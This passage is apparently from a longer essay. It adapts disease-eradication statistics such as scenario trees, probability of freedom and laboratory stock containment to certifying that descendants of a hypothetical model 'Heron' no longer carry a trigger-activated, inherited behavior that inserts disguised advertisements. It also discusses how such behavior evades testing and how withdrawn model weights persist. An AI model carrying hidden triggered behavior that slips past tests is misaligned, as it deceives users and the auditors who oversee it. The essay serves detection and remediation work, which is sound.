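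Even that would cover only the descendants of the corrected model. The hospital's model, the storyteller and the others already in circulation come from the old Heron, and a better correction won't help them until someone applies it to each one. Because their training histories differ, the company would also have to test each corrected descendant separately, even if it used the same method on all of them.

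## Combining negative results across the family

Suppose the company persuades many publishers to correct or withdraw their versions of Heron, and a certifier then tests the remaining models and finds no carriers. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the testing was to find a carrier if there was one.

*Surveillance sensitivity* is the probability that a whole testing program finds at least one carrier if carriers are present at the design prevalence. The *probability of freedom* is the probability that the prevalence of carriers is below the design prevalence, given that the program found none. Public health researchers calculate both for polio, and in Nigeria they could compare the results with what happened later.

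### From one infection to a whole country

Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so researchers use *scenario trees* to estimate how likely a health system is to detect the virus. Martin, Cameron and Greiner published this method in 2007, and Meletis and colleagues call it the current reference method for estimating freedom from disease. A scenario tree lists every step from infection to detection and gives each a probability. It can also divide the population into groups that differ in their risk of infection or their chance of detection.

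Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, built such a tree for wild polio in Nigeria. The health system can detect an infected child through paralysis only if four things happen:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| The infection causes paralysis | 0.5% |
| Someone reports the paralysis to the health system | about 90% |
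| Health workers collect adequate stool samples | about 99% in 2016 |
| The laboratory finds the virus | 97% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.43%, so the system detects about 1 infection in 230 this way. Better reporting or laboratory work would hardly help, because so few infections cause paralysis.

Nigeria also tests sewage. This can detect an infection only if the infected person lives near a sampling site, someone takes a sample while the person is shedding the virus, and the sample is good enough for the laboratory to find the virus in it. The first condition is the weak one, because from 2014 to 2016 only about 3% of a district's population, on average, lived within 5 kilometers of an active site.

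The next step is to go from one infection to the whole population. Suppose that a share p\* of the population is infected, and that the system would detect any one infected person with probability s. Each person then has a probability of p\* × s of being infected and detected. For n people, the surveillance sensitivity is

S = 1 − (1 − p\* × s)^n

because the system fails only if it detects nobody. The same reasoning combines two kinds of surveillance. If paralysis reports have a sensitivity of 4% in a given month and sewage testing has 3%, the chance that both fail is 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93%, so together they have a sensitivity of about 7%.

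Surveillance sensitivity can be low even in a rich country such as Australia. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) used a design prevalence of 1 infection per 100,000 people, or about 199 infections nationwide. Only about 40 of these would be in children under 15, the group in which doctors must report any sudden paralysis. Few of the 40 would be paralyzed, and doctors had taken adequate stool samples from only 29% of the paralyzed children they reported. The sensitivity was 8.2% per month. If doctors had met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and sampling, it would have been 23.8%.

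The method assumes that the program never reports an infection that isn't there. Investigators can come close to this by following up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. A confirmed positive ends the calculation because the population is then not free of infection.

### Updating the probability of freedom

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability of freedom after a clean result. If P is the probability of freedom before the testing (the *prior*) and S is the surveillance sensitivity, the probability afterwards is

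P_after = P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − S))

A clean result means either that the country was free of infection or that it was infected and the surveillance missed it. The formula gives the first case's share of the total probability of a clean result.

The result of one month is the starting point for the next, but the infection may have entered the country in the meantime. If this happens with probability i each month, the probability that the country is infected before the next results come in is

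U = (1 − P) + i − (1 − P) × i

The last term prevents double counting when the country was already infected and the virus also arrived again. After another clean month, the probability of freedom is

P_next = (1 − U) / (1 − U × S)

Nightingale and colleagues started from a 50% prior probability of freedom and set the monthly risk of reintroduction at about 1 in 1,000. With a surveillance sensitivity of 7%, the first clean month raises the probability of freedom to only about 52%. After 23 clean months, it reaches about 83%.

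### Nigeria's two clean periods

Nigeria found no wild polio for 23 months, from August 2014 to June 2016. Nightingale and colleagues estimated surveillance sensitivity at 5% to 9% per month, for a design prevalence of 1 infection per 100,000 children in any one of the country's 774 districts. By the end of the period, the probability of freedom from wild polio was 85.2%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 77.1% to 90.0%.

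In July 2016, polio reappeared in the northeastern state of Borno. The virus was weakly related to one last seen in the region in 2013, which suggests that it had been circulating undetected and had not come from abroad.

Nigeria then had a second clean period, during which it greatly expanded its sewage testing. Monthly sensitivity ranged from 6% to 12%, and the probability of freedom reached 98.2% by August 2020. A commission certified that month that transmission had stopped, and this time the result has held.

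The return of polio in 2016 doesn't refute the 85% estimate, which left about a one in seven chance that the virus was still there. But two periods in one country are a weak test of the method. Nightingale and colleagues also defend their choice of prior and design prevalence partly by noting that the results fit what happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

*Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* (Badizadegan and Thompson, 2025) describes a study with a simpler model, published in August 2015, that gave a higher probability of freedom. It projected that the probability would reach 93% by the end of that year, even if surveillance detected only half of cases. The study applied one detection rate everywhere, but in Borno, armed conflict kept health workers out of the places where the virus survived. The usual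 quality indicators gave little warning, because reports of paralysis were well above the target rate in the vast majority of districts.

The design prevalence made an even larger difference. Nightingale and colleagues repeated the calculation for the first clean period with looser values:

| Design prevalence in any one district | When the probability of freedom passed 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 | After about 4 months |
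| 1 per 10,000 | After about 12 months |
| 1 per 100,000 | Not before polio reappeared |

With either of the looser values, officials could have announced by mid-2015 that they were 95% sure. They might have been technically right, since infection may have been below 1 per 10,000 in every district. But the virus was still circulating, so anyone who took the announcement to mean Nigeria had no polio would have been wrong.

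### The three-year rule

Polio certifiers have traditionally used a simpler rule of three years without a detected case. The Americas met it in 1994. *Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (Eichner and Dietz, 1996) gave the rule a theoretical basis by simulating the spread of the virus among 200,000 people.

The simulation tracks infections that nobody in the real world would see. Vallejo, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the probability of silent circulation of polio in small populations*, explain how to get a probability from it. The researcher runs the simulation many times and collects every gap that follows a paralytic case, whether it ends with another case or with the virus dying out. The probability that the virus is still circulating after t years without a case is then

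C / (C + E)

where C is the number of gaps in which the virus was still circulating after t years without a case, and E is the number in which it had died out by then. If the virus was still circulating in 50 gaps and had died out in 950, the probability is 5%.

Eichner and Dietz found that after two years without a case, the probability of silent infections could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that the virus was gone. After five years, the remaining probability was between 0.1% and 1%.

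These figures depend on assumptions that may not be obvious from the rule itself. Eichner and Dietz assumed that health workers report every paralytic case and that everyone in the population mixes evenly. They also started each run with a paralytic case and stopped it after ten years. Vallejo and colleagues tested the last two choices. In small populations, assuming an initial case made silent circulation seem more likely after long gaps, which errs on the side of caution. Stopping after ten years made it seem less likely, though this mattered little in small populations.

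Uneven mixing matters more. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, modeled a population of one million in which a tenth of the people were poorly vaccinated. When this group was completely isolated and surveillance detected only 10% of its cases, it took almost six years to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone, even though surveillance detected 95% of cases elsewhere. When the group had more contact with others, its infections spread to places with good surveillance, and its own poor surveillance mattered much less.

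The right waiting time also varies from place to place. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) estimated how long it would take to be 95% confident that transmission had stopped if health workers reported every case of paralysis. The estimates were 5 months for an outbreak in Tajikistan and 34 months for one type of the virus in northwestern Nigeria. With realistic reporting, the Nigerian estimate rose to 45 months.

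The three-year figure therefore applies to polio under certain conditions and depends on how fast the virus spreads and how often it paralyzes. A rule like "three years without a complaint" would have no such basis for Heron, whose files don't change while they sit unused. The scenario tree is more useful for models because it counts chances of detection, whatever their source.

### The calculation for Heron's family

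Comparing two independent lists suggested that Heron's family has about 1,200 members, 1,050 of them known. Suppose the test flags 60% of carriers, as measured on planted-behavior controls. Suppose also that the prior is 50% and any carriers are scattered at random through the family.

The certifier first tests 300 of the known models, chosen at random. The testing detects a particular carrier only if the carrier is on the list, the certifier picks it, and the test flags it:

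(1,050 / 1,200) × (300 / 1,050) × 0.6 = 0.15

With a design prevalence of 1%, there would be 12 carriers. The program misses all of them with a probability of about 0.85^12, or 14%, so the surveillance sensitivity is 86%. If the certifier finds no carriers, the probability of freedom is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.88

This means there is an 88% probability that fewer than 1% of the models are carriers. The certifier would have to test about 442 models to raise the surveillance sensitivity to 95%.

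Now suppose the company wants to claim that there are no carriers at all. The design prevalence is a single model, and the certifier tests all 1,050 known models. The surveillance sensitivity is (1,050 / 1,200) × 0.6, or 53%, and the probability of freedom is 68%. The certifier is less confident than before, despite testing three and a half times as many models, because the claim is much stronger.

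The same 1,050 clean results would give a probability of freedom above 99.9% if freedom meant fewer than 12 carriers. As in Nigeria, a reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the behavior was gone. A certificate should therefore state this threshold next to the probability.

Even a perfect test wouldn't fully support the claim of no carriers, because 150 models are unlisted. It would find the carrier only if the carrier was among the known models, so the surveillance sensitivity would be 88% and the probability of freedom 89%. More work on the known models can't raise these figures further.

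The certifier could instead leave the unlisted models out of the claim, as Baron and colleagues left out the areas they hadn't sampled. For the 1,050 known models alone, the probability of freedom would be 71% with the actual test and 100% with a perfect one. Narrowing the claim gains only three percentage points with the actual test, so improving the test should come first.

The 60% sensitivity is uncertain. If it comes from 24 detections among 40 controls, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%. In the example with 300 tests and 12 carriers, the probability of freedom would then be between 80% and 92%. Nightingale and colleagues handled such uncertainty by drawing 1,000 sets of plausible values for the steps in their tree and repeating the calculation for each, and a certifier could do the same.

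The 60% sensitivity should also cover the whole procedure, including the follow-up of suspicious results. If the test wrongly flags 2% of clean models, someone has to investigate about 21 false alarms among the 1,050. An investigator who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real carrier too. If investigators dismiss one in ten of the carriers that the test flags, the procedure's sensitivity is 54%.

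### When two tests miss the same models

A certifier who wants more than 68% can test all the known models again. If the second round is independent of the first, the probability that both miss a known carrier is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The surveillance sensitivity then rises to (1,050 / 1,200) × 0.84, or 74%, and the probability of freedom rises to 79%.

The certifier has to combine the rounds for the known models first and only then allow for the unlisted ones, because both rounds miss the unlisted models for the same reason. Taking 68% as the new prior and applying the surveillance sensitivity of 53% again would wrongly give 82%, because that calculation treats the second round as a new chance to find an unlisted carrier.

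The known models can have the same problem. If the test misses 40% of carriers because none of the questions contains their trigger, asking the same questions again will leave the probability of freedom at 68%. The truth is likely to be somewhere in between:

| Testing of the 1,050 known models, against a single carrier | Surveillance sensitivity | Probability of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 53% | 68% |
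| Two rounds, all misses shared | 53% | 68% |
| Two rounds, half of the misses shared | 66% | 74% |
| Two rounds, independent misses | 74% | 79% |
| One round with a perfect test | 88% | 89% |

The certifier can measure how much the two tests' misses overlap by running both on the same planted-behavior controls. Suppose each test misses 16 of 40 controls. If the misses are independent, both tests should miss about 6 of the same controls. If they both miss the same 15, the second test adds almost nothing. The controls need to include some whose triggers the testers don't know, because otherwise the tests may seem more independent than they are.

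A second test is more likely to be independent if it works in a different way. In Nigeria, sewage testing can detect the many polio infections that paralysis reports miss. For the first clean period, Nightingale and colleagues estimated a 75% probability of freedom from paralysis reports alone and 65% from sewage alone. Both estimates start from even odds, and they equal odds of 3 to 1 and almost 2 to 1. Their product is about 5.6 to 1, or 85%, which matches the combined model's estimate.

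The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.28 between the two systems' sensitivities across districts and months. Conflict can stop both paralysis reporting and sewage collection, so the true figure for 2016 may have been somewhat below 85%. The researchers thought the effect was too small to change their conclusions, but warned that anyone using the method elsewhere should recheck the independence assumption.

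For Heron, a certifier could combine ordinary questions with a relearning test or an examination of activations. But an unknown trigger might cause all three to miss the behavior, just as the conflict in Borno affected both kinds of surveillance.

Carriers can also be so similar that a test finds all of them or none. The calculation for 12 carriers assumed that the test has a separate 60% chance of flagging each one. If instead all 12 inherited the same trigger, and there is a 60% chance that the questions include it, testing 300 models has a surveillance sensitivity of only 58%, and the probability of freedom falls from 88% to 70%. Testing all 1,050 would raise it to just 71%, because the main uncertainty is whether the questions include the trigger.

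A family of models is probably closer to this situation, since its members inherit the behavior from a common source. Nightingale and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own model, which ignores the clustering of infections within groups such as schools. Meletis and colleagues suggest replacing the scenario tree with a *Bayesian belief network* when many parts of a program depend on each other. This is a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which. For Heron, the network could have one node for whether the testers know the trigger, linked to the result of every test.

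### Testing the riskiest models first

So far the certifier has chosen models at random. Testing the models most likely to be carriers can achieve the same surveillance sensitivity with fewer tests. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) calculated the savings for two cattle diseases in Switzerland. The goal was a 99% chance of detecting either disease if it was present on 0.2% of farms.

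For one of the diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, they identified five risk factors, including buying many animals and being close to the border. Switzerland had been free of the disease since 1994, so they asked 15 experts to estimate how much each factor raised the risk. In theory, testing a few dozen farms with all five risk factors would have been enough, but only one of the country's 52,176 cattle farms had all five.

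Blickenstorfer and colleagues therefore combined two samples, a random one of 1,158 farms and one of 83 especially risky farms. Each had a 90% chance of detecting the disease, so both would miss it only 1% of the time. This required 1,241 farms in total, compared with 2,259 for random sampling alone, and the survey cost 40% less. For the second disease, whose risk factors made less difference, the number of farms fell from 2,243 to 1,750 and the cost fell by only 8%.

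The ranking of Heron's descendants by how they were made can serve the same purpose. Suppose 300 of the known models are four times as likely to be carriers as the rest of the family. The certifier could then reach the surveillance sensitivity of 86% for 12 carriers by testing about 131 of these models, instead of 300 models chosen at random.

The reduction in testing depends on how accurate the risk estimate is. If the 300 models are no riskier than the others, the 131 tests have a surveillance sensitivity of 56%, but the certifier will still report 86%. Watkins and colleagues found that assuming polio was more common in younger children raised their estimate of monthly sensitivity from 8.2% to 13.8%, without any additional children being tested.

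Certifiers should therefore follow the Swiss example and test some models at random as well. If the ranking is wrong, the random sample still provides evidence. It can also reveal the mistake, for example if it includes a carrier from a group the certifier had considered safe.

### How much the prior decides

The prior can influence the result more than the tests do. The table below gives the probability of freedom for the two Heron examples with different priors.

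| Prior | 300 models tested, against 12 carriers | All 1,050 known models tested, against a single carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 19% |
| 50% | 88% | 68% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% |

A company that needs to be 95% sure that no model in the family carries the behavior could reach that figure with these tests if it were already 90% sure, but most of its confidence would then come from its own opinion before testing.

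A prior of 50% can be a strong assumption. Nightingale and colleagues concede that it could be optimistic for a country that detected polio only a month earlier. They suggest asking experts for their estimates and considering whether the last detection came at the end of a recent epidemic or was the final case in a chain of transmission that was already dying out.

A 50% probability is very optimistic for the claim that none of Heron's 1,200 descendants is a carrier. If the company's correction failed independently in 1% of the models, there would be about 12 carriers, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 100,000. A 50% chance of no carriers would require a failure rate of only about 1 model in 1,700. The company would need evidence that its method was that reliable, and would also have to reach every model, including the 150 that nobody has found.

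The surveillance sensitivity doesn't depend on the prior, so a certificate should always report it. Readers who disagree with the certifier's prior can then use their own. In the earlier claim about Heron's descendants, the sensitivity was the 95% chance of finding a case if 1% or more of the files were cases. If a certificate also gives a probability of freedom, it should do so for several priors, including one chosen by someone outside the company.

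### What waiting can add when new models keep appearing

When an infection can return from abroad, even endless clean months can't bring the probability of freedom to 100%. Each month of surveillance adds some confidence, and each month's risk of reintroduction removes some. The two eventually balance when the probability of infection before each month's results, U, equals i / S. The highest probability of freedom that the country can reach is therefore

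P_max = (1 − i/S) / (1 − i)

as long as i is smaller than S. For Australia, Watkins and colleagues used a monthly risk of introduction of 0.28% and an average sensitivity of 8.4%, which gives a maximum of 96.9%. For a design prevalence of 1 per million, the monthly sensitivity was only 0.9%. The probability of freedom was then 56.5% after five clean years and 69.3% after twenty.

New descendants of Heron also keep appearing, and some may come from copies of the old version. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone makes a new carrier. If the certifier stops testing when the probability that the family has no carriers reaches 68%, that probability falls to about 53% after a year.

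Suppose instead that the certifier tests each month's new models as well as the old ones. With a surveillance sensitivity of 53% each month, the formula gives a maximum of 98%. But the formula assumes that every month brings a new chance to find an infection that the surveillance missed. This is reasonable for polio, because the virus keeps infecting new people, and any of them might be paralyzed. A model that has the unwanted behavior, however, doesn't change from month to month, so if the test missed it in January, the same questions will probably miss it again in February.

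If repeated tests add nothing, only the first test of each new model counts. The probability of freedom then falls from 68% to about 60% in a year and keeps falling after that. Testing new arrivals slows the decline but doesn't reverse it. To regain confidence, the certifier has to find more of the unlisted models or develop tests that detect what the earlier ones missed.

Waiting can still help if something could expose a carrier in the meantime. Every month, people use the models in ways that testers didn't think of, and some may notice the behavior and report it. The certifier can treat these reports as another branch of the scenario tree. Before anyone can report the behavior, a carrier has to be in use, and a user has to ask it a suitable question, recognize the behavior, and know where to report it. The last two steps are unlikely for a disguised advertisement. The certifier could estimate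 the probability of this branch by giving volunteers planted controls without telling them what is wrong, and counting how many report the problem.

People also build new models from old ones, and testing the new ones can reveal carriers that the certifier can't access. Suppose the hospital's private model is still a carrier, and five clinics publish models fine-tuned from it. If all five inherited the habit and the test has an independent 60% chance of flagging each one, it would miss all five about 1% of the time. But if the five share a trigger that the testers don't know, the test would miss them all. A waiting period for models is therefore better measured by how many new descendants the certifier has tested, and how different the tests were, than by months.

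## Securing the copies and data that remain

Even when nobody is running a carrier, the old Heron may still be on the company's backup disks, on a download site, and on the laptops of people who tried it once. Running any of these copies could bring the painkiller habit back within minutes. Health authorities have the same problem after the last case of a disease, because laboratories still have the virus in their freezers.

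### What remained of rinderpest

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed 80 to 90% of the animals in herds without immunity. The last reported outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and in 2011 the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WOAH declared the disease eradicated. Vaccination has since stopped, so almost no cattle would be protected if the virus escaped from a laboratory.

Just after the declaration, Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues surveyed veterinary authorities and laboratories to find out who still had the virus, and asked the laboratories to pass the questionnaire on to others (*Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, 2013). They found 44 laboratories in 35 countries with material containing the virus. They had information on 150 countries, and by extrapolating to the rest they estimated that 41 countries held such material.

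The official records were poor. Fourteen national authorities told the researchers that they had a complete and current inventory, but laboratories in six of these countries reported types of virus that the authority had not listed. Later surveys found similar gaps. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* (Hamilton, Visser and colleagues, 2015) describes a country that reported no stocks in the first survey, then discovered some and reported them in the second. Some samples could be in universities or private laboratories that had little contact with the authorities. Others were poorly labelled or had been collected to study a different disease.

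*Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of institutes known to hold rinderpest virus had fallen to 14, in 12 countries, by 2021. The researchers interviewed staff at 11 of the 14. Several directors did not know exactly what they were storing. Two of the six institutes that lacked international approval to hold the virus had no plans to destroy it or hand it over.

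Consolidation is worth the effort because each holder adds to the chance of an accident. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of an escape in a given year (an arbitrary figure), the chance of at least one escape that year would be 36% with 44 laboratories, 13% with 14, and 2% with two.

Budke and colleagues also describe a rinderpest stock that nobody had known to look for. Researchers analyzing stored samples of peste des petits ruminants, the sheep and goat disease that Baron and colleagues tested for in Armenia and Georgia, found rinderpest sequences in one of them. Earlier material from the same stock was clean, so the contamination probably happened inside the institute, most likely in the late 1990s, when staff were handling both viruses. The institute destroyed the contaminated samples, checked everything else it had handled in that period, and decided to test its peste des petits ruminants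 samples for rinderpest before sharing them.

A company could make the same mistake with data. If it used the old Heron to write or grade examples for several projects, a data set for an unrelated model may contain Heron's answers under a label that doesn't mention Heron. The company should check everything it produced while the old Heron was in use, including projects unrelated to medicine.

### Destroying the virus but keeping its sequence

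Many laboratories were reluctant to destroy samples that might have scientific value. In 2015, FAO and WOAH started a program called Sequence and Destroy to make this easier. A laboratory reads the complete genome of each virus, deposits the sequence in a public database, and then destroys the sample.

The Pirbright Institute in England had collected rinderpest samples since the 1960s. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* (King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues, 2020) reports 123 complete or nearly complete genomes determined there, from 51 distinct wild viruses as well as vaccine strains. Scientists already know how to produce live rinderpest virus from a copy of its genome, so the institute no longer had to keep a virus to be able to study it again. The sequences could also help trace the source of any future outbreak.

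But other people can read the sequences too. Breman raises this concern about smallpox because researchers have already built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Destroying every vial of smallpox virus would therefore not rule out its return.

Models have no direct equivalent of this program. A weight file is itself information, so a complete record of it would be another copy of the model. But a company can keep the file's digital fingerprint, which can't be used to rebuild the model, along with the written description of the behavior, the test questions and the results. If it also keeps the original training data and code, somebody could train a similar carrier again, though at great expense.

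### Smallpox and polio

Authorities reduced the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus much further. According to Breman, 76 once had it, six still had it by May 1980, and only two are known to have it now, one in Russia and one in the United States. Experts convened by the World Health Organization inspect both every two years.

The 1978 outbreak in Birmingham, England, showed why the number mattered. The last natural case of smallpox had occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following year, the virus escaped from a Birmingham laboratory and, according to Breman, traveled through ducting to a photographer's office on the floor above. The photographer died. Neither more thorough surveillance in Somalia nor a longer wait after the last natural case could have prevented the outbreak.

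Forgotten stocks can also turn up decades later. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found smallpox virus that nobody had known was there.

For polio, containment began before eradication was complete. An international commission certified in 2015 that wild type 2 virus was gone, and in 2019 that type 3 was, while type 1 continued to circulate. Under the World Health Organization's Global Action Plan for Poliovirus Containment, whose fourth edition appeared in 2022, a laboratory or vaccine maker with either of the eradicated wild types must destroy the virus, transfer it, or become a "poliovirus-essential facility". Such a facility needs a purpose such as vaccine production or important research, and national auditors must certify its safeguards in stages. Separate guidance covers stool and other samples collected for unrelated reasons in places where polio was circulating,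 since these may also contain the virus.

Authorities can also monitor the holders for leaks. In late 2022, sewage testing around Dutch facilities that work with poliovirus detected wild type 3 virus, and investigators traced it to an infected employee. A company could similarly search download sites regularly for the fingerprints of the carriers it has kept.

### What counts as remaining material

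The rinderpest rules in effect require holders to report any material from which somebody could get a working virus. This includes live virus, vaccines, tissue from infected animals and full-length copies of the genome, but not fragments of genetic material that could not become part of a replicating virus.

The same principle applies to models. Material counts if somebody could use it to restore the behavior, and this includes more than finished models. Retiring the Nerdy personality was not enough to remove OpenAI's goblins, partly because the company's training data contained them. The table lists the main kinds of material for Heron. "Fencing off" means keeping something but restricting who can use it and for what.

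| Material | Can the company find it? | Can the company delete it? | If not, how can it be fenced off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Its own copies and most public ones, but not private downloads | Its own; hosting sites can remove public ones | Hosts can block new uploads of known files |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Usually, if it kept good records; backups are easy to overlook | Yes | Restricted storage |
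| Adapters | Its own and those whose publishers name Heron; small files spread easily | Its own; hosts can remove public ones | Hosts can attach a warning that names the affected parent |
| Data sets generated by Heron | Its own and those that credit Heron; rarely after someone has mixed them into a larger set | Its own | Labels and filters that keep them out of training |
| Reward models (models that score answers during training) | Usually, because few people outside the company have them | Yes | Restricted to audits |
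| Logs of conversations reused in training | Its own, but not those of people who ran Heron themselves | Often, unless the law requires it to keep them | Storage that training programs cannot read |

The company shouldn't delete checkpoints before testing them. A checkpoint saved before the disguised advertisements entered the training data would be free of their influence, and retraining from it would take less compute than starting over. An adapter can bring the behavior back when combined with the right base model, even though it does nothing by itself.

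Generated data sets are harder to judge. Because of subliminal learning, searching them for the brand name is not enough. The safest rule is to quarantine everything the old Heron wrote, except data sets the company has tested by training a student model on them.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public data set of five billion captioned images, distributed as links. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the data set included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, and its publishers withdrew it that month. In August 2024 they released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the images that investigators had detected.

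Withdrawing LAION-5B did not remove other data sets built from the same source. One of these, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Nor did the withdrawal remove models that developers had already trained. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces one of them, PLIP, whose developers had used only 32,000 images from LAION-5B and had not filtered them rigorously. Products built on such models stayed online after the withdrawal.

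Outsiders often can't tell whether the data set played any part in newer models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) observes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. Stability AI said it had used LAION data for early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion, but for a 2024 version it mentioned only "a wide variety of data".

PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reported two recommendations from David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation. Anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B should delete it or have it cleaned, and legitimate sites should stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. He hoped to make that version disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, which is realistic but falls well short of deletion.

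### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by Runway, was trained on LAION data. In August 2024 it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month. Then it disappeared from the site, as its critics reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Another site, Civitai, still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives.

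The model also came back to Hugging Face, where the software group Comfy-Org uploaded an archive copy. On its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, Comfy-Org explained that Runway had taken the original down and that people might still need the model, for example to test older software. The page lists 1,098 models fine-tuned from the model.

The archive contains two versions of the model. One is identical to Runway's file, so a search by fingerprint would find it. The other stores the weights at 16-bit precision and has text added at the start of the file, so its fingerprint is different even though it produces nearly the same images. A host that wanted to block every copy would have to compare the weights themselves, as the methods for inferring parentage do.

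Software that fetches a model by name fails when the name disappears, which gives people who have no interest in abuse a reason to upload the file again. The company behind Heron could prevent some of these uploads by putting the corrected model at the old address, so most programs would switch to it automatically.

### How banned models stay available

People sometimes preserve a model because a site has banned it. In 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove models that imitate real people after a short warning period. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized on Discord to copy the models, and how hundreds of members continued to find removed models and upload them to Hugging Face. Because the warning gave users time to act, a company that wants to withdraw a carrier should ask hosts to remove it first. It should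 explain why immediately afterwards, because owners of descendants still need to hear about the flaw quickly.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured how well such copying works. They collected 23,947 image models whose publishers openly advertised them for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About a third were listed on CivArchive, which indexes models from other sites and publishes no content policy. Of those 8,318 models, 997 (12%) had been removed from Civitai but were still available.

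The copies were also concentrated. CivArchive's links to Hugging Face led to 942 repositories uploaded by only 424 accounts, and two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files. Most of the repositories had a missing or empty description, so a moderator searching by keyword would miss them. A host that compared file fingerprints could easily find many of the copies, at least until uploaders began altering the files.

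People do not necessarily switch to a cleaner replacement. Stability AI filtered adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that researchers who searched for three terms related to nudity found more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models and 128 for the 2.x models. Filtering made the new models less attractive for this purpose, and people who wanted the old behavior kept using the old models.

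People are unlikely to organize to preserve Heron's advertisements for a painkiller. When a behavior is accidental, the surviving copies will mostly be ones that people forgot about or kept for other reasons. A withdrawal should therefore work better for Heron than it did for these image generators. But if a behavior is useful to somebody, the certifier should expect that person to keep a copy that has it.

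### Orders to delete models

Governments can order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC order required the company to delete certain photos and what it had made from them, including face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a person's face.

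The order also covered the models. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote its definition, which includes "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the biometric information at issue. Because of the words "in part", a model fine-tuned from an affected one would presumably count too. JOLT Digest recounts that in earlier privacy settlements, Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the models they had developed with the data.

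Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in sworn statements. The threat of a perjury charge discourages lying but does not prevent honest mistakes. The six veterinary authorities whose inventories left out some of their countries' rinderpest virus may have believed that their lists were complete.

A more recent case shows that outsiders may learn little about a deletion. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. On April 7, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos*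 (2026).

By then Clarifai had held the photos for 12 years. It told the congressional office that it had not shared the data with anyone else, but a company can share a model without sharing its data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether derived or licensed models still exist elsewhere, or how long the deleted models were in use.

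No test can prove that a digital file has no other copies. Still, a company can offer better evidence than a signed statement. It could list every affected file by fingerprint before deleting anything, let an auditor search its storage and backups for those fingerprints, and disclose which customers received a model. The auditor could then test the company's later models for the behavior, since finding it would suggest that some material had survived.

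### Recall under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. National authorities can order similar measures for an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, if the system presents a risk.

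The Act defines withdrawal of a system as preventing it from being made available in the supply chain, and recall as getting it back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. A company can do all of this with a chatbot that runs on its own servers. The makers of an open-weight model can stop offering it, but they cannot disable the copies that other people have downloaded.

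The rules also fit a family of models poorly. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on clinic letters takes a tiny fraction of that. A request addressed to Heron's developer would therefore not bind the hospital, and the Commission could not treat the hospital as the provider of a separate general-purpose model. Authorities would have to find out that the hospital's system existed and then act against it under the other rules.

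### Why an open release cannot be undone

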